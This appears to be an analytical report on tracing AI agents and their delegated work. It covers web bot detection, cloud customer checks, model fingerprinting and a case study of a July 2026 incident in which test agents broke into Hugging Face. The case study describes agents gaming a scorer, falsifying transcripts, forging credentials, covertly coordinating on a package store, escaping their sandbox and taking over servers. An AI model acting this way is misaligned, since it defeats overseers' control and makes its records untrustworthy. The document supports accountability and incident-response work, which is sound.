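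Recognising AI agents from their behaviour on a website is possible but not yet routine. For *FP-Agent*, Ethan Wang (2026) built a test website and recorded seven browsing agents and a group of people booking flights, shopping and using a forum. Cloudflare's bot detection detected one of the seven agents. Wang's classifier, which used differences in typing, scrolling and mouse movement, detected all seven, though it had been trained on examples of those agents.

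*Whose Agent Are You?* (Kang, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that only 2% of the 10,000 most popular websites actively block bots. This could change quickly if a large company changed its default settings. Cloudflare, which carries over 16% of internet traffic, began blocking AI crawlers by default in July 2025. Over the next six months, nearly seven times as many sites blocked AI crawlers as blocked traditional search crawlers, according to *Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026).

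Crawlers copy pages in bulk for a single company, and a site owner who blocks them may still be happy to serve an agent sent by a customer. Cloudflare's *The age of agents* draws this distinction and presents Web Bot Auth, a method for bots and agents to sign their requests so that websites can recognise them. The method helps only with agents that choose to sign.

Provider S is in a stronger position than a shop, because its callers already need a key. It could require a certificate before issuing a key for automated use. Like a limit on actions, this would protect S without stopping the rented machine.

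### What a rental firm has to know about its customers

If A rented the machine under a made-up name, an identity check might have prevented the rental or left a record of who was responsible. In January 2024, the US Department of Commerce proposed a "know your customer" rule that would require US cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers (reproduced in Justia, 2024). AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, lists the rule as proposed but not enacted. Its entry, *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, relies on a copy from March 2025, but no final version appears to have followed by early December 2026. Ansari notes that one of the two executive orders behind the proposal lost its force in January 2025.

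The US rules in force serve export control. A final rule of 15 January in the Federal Register (2026) requires companies in China or Macau that receive certain chips under licence to screen their customers to prevent unauthorised remote access. A broader rule took effect on 19 November. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), suppliers now need a licence for advanced chips if they know that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing power to companies that are based, or whose parent company is based, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, the government's measure of computing power, or roughly 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips.

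Before November, US export controls did not stop data centres from giving these customers remote access, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The rule now gives large data centres a strong reason to find out where their customers' parent companies are based, but no reason to find out which agent started a machine. A machine with one or two chips would barely count towards the threshold.

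Checking how customers use rented machines wouldn't identify the agent either. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) suggests that cloud firms ask customers what their large workloads are for, then test the answers with automated classifiers. Ansari reports that such classifiers have identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs, using signals such as power draw and network traffic. Nobody has systematically tested them on customers who disguise their work. A's recruited model is answering prompts rather than training, and thousands of other rented machines may be doing the same, so even a perfect classifier would not connect it with A.

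Ansari notes other gaps in customer checks. A customer whom one firm refuses can spread the work over several others, and rental records don't cover hardware people own. One proposal would cover private hardware by building chips with an allowance that falls with each computation, so that they stop unless someone renews it. This is similar to renewable permission for a delegated job, but it applies to the chip rather than the task, so someone who wanted to stop one agent's work would still have to know which chip was running it. Ansari cites an estimate that such chip controls would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to come into wide use.

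### Recognising a model from its answers

An investigator may have only the model's output, but researchers have become quite good at telling which model produced a text. The most accurate methods ask the model a chosen question. In *One Sequence Is Enough*, Meng, Sun and colleagues (2026) asked 51 models to list 294 whole numbers between 1 and 355 on instinct, then trained a classifier to recognise each model's habits in choosing numbers. It identified the right model 92.7% of the time from a single list and 97.1% from four. *System Attribution in LLM Brand Recommendations* (2026) reports that an earlier method, LLMmap, needed eight questions to distinguish 42 model versions with over 95% accuracy. But the operator can question the model on the rented machine only if it can log in or if A left the model open to outside requests.

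Recognising a model from ordinary text is harder. Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026), in *Every Model Leaves a Trace*, tested this with eight models from different families, where guessing would be right 12.5% of the time:

| Text and task | Accuracy | Accuracy by guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited answers from eight models | 81% | 12.5% |
| The same answers after paraphrasing and removal of formatting, capitals and punctuation | 56% | 12.5% |
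| Rewriting a text | 36% | 12.5% |
| Combining several sources | 39% | 12.5% |
| Pairs of related Llama models | 61–72% | 50% |

The results for rewriting and combining sources are the most relevant to Agent A, because recruited models often do this work. Modarres and colleagues suggest that accuracy falls on these tasks because the tasks leave a model less freedom in what it writes. The right model was also always among the candidates in the tests, which an investigator can't take for granted when anyone can publish a new version.

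Even perfect recognition would identify only the model, not the copy, because every copy of the same file tends to produce the same patterns in its text. SentinelLABS found Llama and Qwen2 models together on 40,694 of the open servers. An investigator who knew that a text came from a Llama model would therefore have at least that many machines to consider, in addition to hosting companies, rented machines and private computers that the scan couldn't reach.

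A customised model is easier to single out. Modarres and colleagues fine-tuned two open-weights models with LoRA, a method that needs little compute and adds a small adjustment to a model's parameters. The stronger the adjustment, the easier it was to distinguish the fine-tuned model from the original. If A's operator had fine-tuned a model and kept it private, recognising that model's writing would come close to recognising the operator's own work. The operator would also have the copy needed for comparison.

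### What provider S could learn from the calls

At ten past twelve, Agent A has been off for ten minutes, but the model on the rented machine is still sending requests to S. These may be the only sign of its activity that anyone outside the rental firm can see. S could learn the following from them:

| What S has | What it could work out | What it still wouldn't know |
|---|---|---|
| API key | Which account is paying | Whether the account holder knows about the machine |
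| Network address and time | Which rental firm owns the address | Which of the firm's customers is using it |
| Encryption settings and request headers | What kind of software is calling | Which running copy it is |
| Prompts | What the task is about, perhaps with file names | Who set the task |
| Self-issued certificate, if there is one | Whether the same key signed earlier requests | Whether A really is the ancestor |
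| Timing of the requests | That something is still running | What the model does between calls |

If the key belongs to the operator, the quickest check is to look at the operator's account at S, which will show requests still arriving after A's shutdown. These requests will stand out if A used a separate key for the rented machine, but not if all the research assistants share one. If A opened its own account at S, the operator may not know that S is involved.

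The network address is the best lead to the machine. S can look up which rental firm owns the address, and the firm can check which of its machines was using it at 12:10. If several machines share the address, the firm will need more detail about the connection. S probably wouldn't disclose a customer's address to a stranger, but it could send its own report to the firm, which can switch off the machine without knowing anything about Agent A. The firm might first want evidence of harm or a request from its own customer, since S can report only that the requests are continuing and may have no complaint about them.

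Kang and colleagues recorded encryption settings, request headers, timing and on-page behaviour at their own website. In a controlled test, they used these traces to distinguish six kinds of agent from one another, from people and from traditional crawlers with 100% accuracy. S would have fewer traces to use, because requests to a model's API involve no mouse movements or scrolling. At best, it might recognise the software that A's operator uses.

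S can block the key on its own, but it may be better to wait. Blocking would end the requests that show the machine is still running, and the software might switch to another provider that knows nothing about the case. Unless the requests are harmful, S should record the address, alert the rental firm, and block the key only once the machine is off.

The same search is slower if the model runs on private hardware. The address then leads to an internet provider, which may need a legal order before it identifies the subscriber. SentinelLABS warns that attackers can route their traffic through open model servers in people's homes, so the subscriber may also be innocent.

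None of this is possible if the model doesn't need S. An open-weights model that already has its instructions and files can work for hours without contacting another company. The operator's only lead might then be the bill for the rented machine, and the operator wouldn't find that bill if A had paid from an account the operator didn't know about.

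## Whether tracing works on an agent that does not cooperate

Agent A never tried to hide anything. Its operator lost track of the work because a reseller dropped a field or nobody kept a record. The proposals mostly assume an agent like this, which attaches its identifier honestly or runs on software that does. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The reports on that incident show how much people can trace when agents disregard their instructions.

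### The break-in at Hugging Face

The test, ExploitGym, gives an agent a program to break into and a particular flaw to use. OpenAI had blocked the agents' direct access to the internet and meant to keep them from communicating with each other. Many of the 898 tasks may have been impossible, since no model had solved 198 of them, according to OpenAI's technical report. Agents that got stuck looked for ways to cheat, and some found that they could leave messages for one another in a shared store of software packages. From there they reached the internet and then Hugging Face's servers, mainly to find out how the test's automatic scorer worked.

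Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates the risks of AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research investigated the agents' behaviour on OpenAI's premises. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, give these figures:

- About 1,200 agents used the main message board.
- About 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face.
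- The agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July.
- The investigators had transcripts of about 1,300 agent runs, and agents had altered roughly 7% of these in places.

About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model, with some of its usual safeguards switched off.

OpenAI decided what the investigators could examine. The period they could study ended on 13 July, which excluded the agents' later attack on OpenAI's systems. They also could not study earlier training runs, in which agents had used similar message boards since May, or assess OpenAI's safeguards and its response. They could request data but not search OpenAI's systems, and they could not run the research model, which OpenAI had withdrawn. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, though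 Wijk and colleagues say the text notes any removal that was important to their conclusions.

The transcripts were so long that the investigators had AI agents do most of the reading. These agents were based on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. The investigators caught several errors in the agents' work and could not rule out that the model had misled them, so the figures are approximate.

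### Recruitment by message

OpenAI's own software had started the tens of thousands of agents, each on its own task. Complete and accurate ancestor links would therefore have shown little connection between them except that they were all taking the same test.

The agents recruited one another by posting messages. One coordinator sent hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all those on the board while it was active, and the recipients often passed parts of the work on. Wijk and colleagues chose 30 agents at random and found that nine had at some point received work that originated with this coordinator. The coordinator had taken over from an earlier agent with the same task, which had less of its computing budget left and posted its notes on the board. The earlier agent had not started the coordinator, so no parent-child link would have recorded the handover, and shutting down the earlier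 agent afterwards would not have stopped the project.

Messages do leave evidence, however. The investigators picked 100 messages at random and searched the transcripts for the source of each one. They found the exact action behind 93. For another six, they found an agent that had probably written or generated the message. They could do this only because OpenAI had kept both the messages and the transcripts.

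Establishing whom a message influenced is harder. Wijk and colleagues had an AI agent classify the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. It classified 97 as wanting access to the scorer or information about it, and 25 as following an assignment or a division of labour. An agent could have several motives, and nobody checked the classifications in detail. If they are roughly right, most of the agents joined because they had read what others were doing. A delegation record can't show that influence, because nobody delegated anything.

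Suppose Agent A had posted a request for help on a board that its operator's five hundred research assistants could all read, and another assistant had acted on it. At noon, a search for A's descendants would find the hosted agent at R and the model on the rented machine, but not the other assistant. The operator would have to search the messages for A's name, then decide whether each agent that had replied was working for A or for its own user.

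### Stolen keys and honest names

Until early July, many of OpenAI's research workloads shared one credential for the package store, so a request that used it could have come from any of them. On 10 July, according to OpenAI, an agent found 14 working credentials of Hugging Face users in a public dataset and posted them on the board. Any agent that used one would have looked to Hugging Face like the credential's owner.

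The agents also forged credentials. On 13 July, they stole the key that the package store used to sign administrator credentials and used it to forge one, which the store accepted because the signature was valid. Six days later, agents in a separate test run, using a different model, found key material that the earlier agents had left behind and forged another. The store and two groups of agents had now all signed credentials with the same key. In June, an agent had exploited a flaw to make the store issue it a genuine administrator credential, without stealing a key.

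Tying each key to one program, as Dantuluri and Sundi's broker does, wouldn't help once an agent had taken over that program.

The agents had trouble identifying one another too. On 13 July, one of them accidentally posted under another's name and set off an unwanted action. Another agent noted in its reasoning that anyone could post under any name. Agents then began to sign their messages, and by the end of the day 19 had posted public keys and signed 429 messages. A signature let readers check that a message came from whoever had posted the key, but no outside authority had confirmed who that was. At least one agent apparently acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

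Yet Wijk and colleagues found that each unsigned name usually belonged to one agent, and that agents tried to avoid confusion. An agent that wanted a reply on the board had a reason to use a consistent name, but it had no such reason when breaking into Hugging Face. The unsigned names, being mostly accurate, were more useful for tracing than valid signatures made with a stolen key.

### Altered records

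The agents' reasoning shows that they expected an automatic scorer to read their transcripts and check how they had solved the task, but OpenAI had not set up such a check. Agents developed ways to falsify transcripts, and at least 96 of the transcripts contain false results. All the alterations the investigators found were small, obvious tests, though a more thorough forgery would have been harder to detect.

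Agents could edit some log files on their own machines, but this didn't affect the transcripts, which OpenAI recorded by another route. The investigators found no case before 13 July in which an agent changed a transcript entry after OpenAI had recorded it. The agents instead altered information before it reached the recorder, which a separate record store can't prevent. Kühlewind and Birkholz call for records from the service where an action took effect. These are safer, provided the agent hasn't taken over that service too.

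The alterations also left traces, because an agent had to prepare before falsifying a result, and those preparations were visible in its transcript. A careful reader could therefore tell where the transcript became unreliable.

The two reports appear to conflict on how far the tampering went. According to OpenAI, none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors see. Wijk and colleagues found false results in the transcripts that OpenAI gave them. Both statements could be true if those transcripts are separate from the logs that the graders and monitors see, but neither report says so. Wijk and colleagues give specific examples, so it is safer to assume that false entries can reach the records of the company running the agents.

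The message board is weaker evidence than the transcripts because the agents could write to it directly. The investigators saw agents try to edit or delete messages but never saw them succeed. However, agents had gained administrator access to the package store before OpenAI copied the board on 20 July, so that copy may be incomplete.

### How long it took to identify the attacker

Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. According to SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model*, Hugging Face described the attacker as an autonomous agent framework that seemed to be built on a security research tool. The company could tell that an AI agent was responsible, but it did not say whose. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

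According to press accounts and OpenAI's report, OpenAI received an alert on 19 July and linked the activity to its own agents the next day. The report says the alert, at 12:03 UTC, concerned unusual activity inside OpenAI's own systems, and nothing connected it with Hugging Face at that point. On 20 July, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an account at another company, and asked Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them during its own response, and said that its investigation had turned up the name of OpenAI's package server and the same outside account. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, gives a similar account based on OpenAI's talk at a security conference.

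The one-day figure counts only from OpenAI's alert:

| Starting point | Time until OpenAI made the link on 20 July |
|---|---|
| First confirmed leak from a Hugging Face server, 11 July | 9 days |
| Hugging Face locks the agents out, 13 July | 7 days |
| Hugging Face discloses the break-in, 16 July | 4 days |
| Alert inside OpenAI, 19 July | 1 day |

The job at R took six hours, so even a one-day delay would have been too long. Neither report mentions an agent identifier in connection with this discovery. The investigators matched stolen credentials, a server name and a storage account, none of which was made for tracing agents. These clues led them to a company, but working out which agents had done what took further analysis, much of it in August.

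### What stopped the agents

At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, many of the agents on the board stopped at the same moment. The eleven agents that the investigators ranked as the most important coordinators of the attack had all stopped by early that morning. Wijk and colleagues think some outside process probably killed the agents, since none had discussed running out of budget together. They don't know what the process was and didn't check how the transcripts ended. OpenAI's report gives no cause. Many of the agents that stopped belonged to two batches with different start times, which suggests a fault or limit that affected whole batches. There is no sign that anyone used an identifier to pick out the attackers.

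The attack continued without its main coordinators, but it slowed. Hugging Face counted 7,677 actions by the attackers on 11 July, 3,892 on 12 July and 1,130 on 13 July, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. The loss of the coordinators was probably not the only reason for the decline, because the agents had also found nothing useful about the scorer. The remaining agents could carry on because the credentials, tools and notes were all on the board. On the afternoon of 12 July, agents copied a large private dataset to OpenAI's test environment, and just after midnight they downloaded Hugging Face source code. By 13 July another agent had become an important coordinator.

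Hugging Face ended the attack on its systems on 13 July by cutting off the agents' access. It also had them locked out of a machine they were using as a relay, which belonged to a customer of the cloud company Modal. The last action it could reconstruct was at 14:14 UTC that day, according to a passage quoted by skybrian in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*. Hugging Face did this without knowing who the attacker was, which supports the case for limiting agents' actions at the service.

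It did not stop the agents, which could go on running at OpenAI. On 19 July, OpenAI began stopping every active ExploitGym run, whether or not its agent had joined the attack. This was sensible because the agents were taking a test and no customer depended on their work. Provider R would find a similar shutdown much harder to justify, because it would also stop 399 other jobs under the reseller's account.

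Even the company running the copies had difficulty finding them all. By 23 July, OpenAI had reportedly shut down all workloads that used the research model's family. It then found one more version in light use and shut that down on 29 July.

### Labels applied outside the agent

Supporters of identifiers can reply that an agent's honesty matters much less if the agent never handles its own label. The host (the company whose machines run the agent) or a gateway could attach the label to each outgoing request. Some proposals already work this way. In Chan and colleagues' scheme, the company running an instance can issue its identifier, and Mishra and Sharad's gateway adds a delegation ID without the agent's help. OpenAI is developing tools to find and halt tests by workload type, agent type or evaluation task. Those categories are broader than a single running copy, but an agent can't escape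 them by changing its name on a message board.

The reply holds well for work that stays inside the host's systems. OpenAI's transcripts showed which run had written a message, whatever name the agent had used. But the investigators had to search very long transcripts to find the match, and their whole analysis used about $400,000 of computing credits. If the package store had recorded a label from the host with every message, the investigators could have looked up the author directly, and responders could have stopped that one agent while it was still running.

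This protection lasts only while the agent can't control whatever applies the label. On 9 July, agents gained full control of the virtual machine around their sandbox, and on 19 July other agents took over a server underneath the package store. They could have changed or removed any label that software on those machines applied. Applying the labels at a separate gateway would have been safer, as long as the agents couldn't take that over too. For a similar reason, OpenAI now plans to put two independent layers of network controls around high-risk tests.

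Labels also fail when the agent finds a way around the gateway or sends its requests through somebody else's machine. The agents reached Hugging Face partly through the Modal customer's machine, which they had broken into. Even if OpenAI had correctly labelled the connection to that machine, Hugging Face would have received a new request without the label. A reseller might agree to forward identifiers, but the owner of a hacked machine doesn't know there is anything to forward. Once Hugging Face had supplied the name of the package server, though, OpenAI could still have used the labels in its own logs to work back from the server to particular agents.

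A label on each message would not show which agents the message had influenced, either. The store could also record which agents read the board, but an agent that opened the board's top level received a list of everything there. That list had grown to 14 megabytes by the evening of 9 July. A log of reads would therefore connect almost every agent with every other.

In one case, tracing worked but the agents kept running. On 27 June, two weeks before the break-in, a monitoring tool detected suspicious scanning inside OpenAI's research network. Responders correctly traced it to an ExploitGym test whose agents were using the package store as a message board. The staff on call advised that the test did not need to be stopped. With a more precise label, they might have known which agents were involved, but they already knew enough to stop the whole run.

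OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not understand the significance of the messages at the time. Under its new procedure, staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. OpenAI is also working on a way to end a test automatically if nobody responds.
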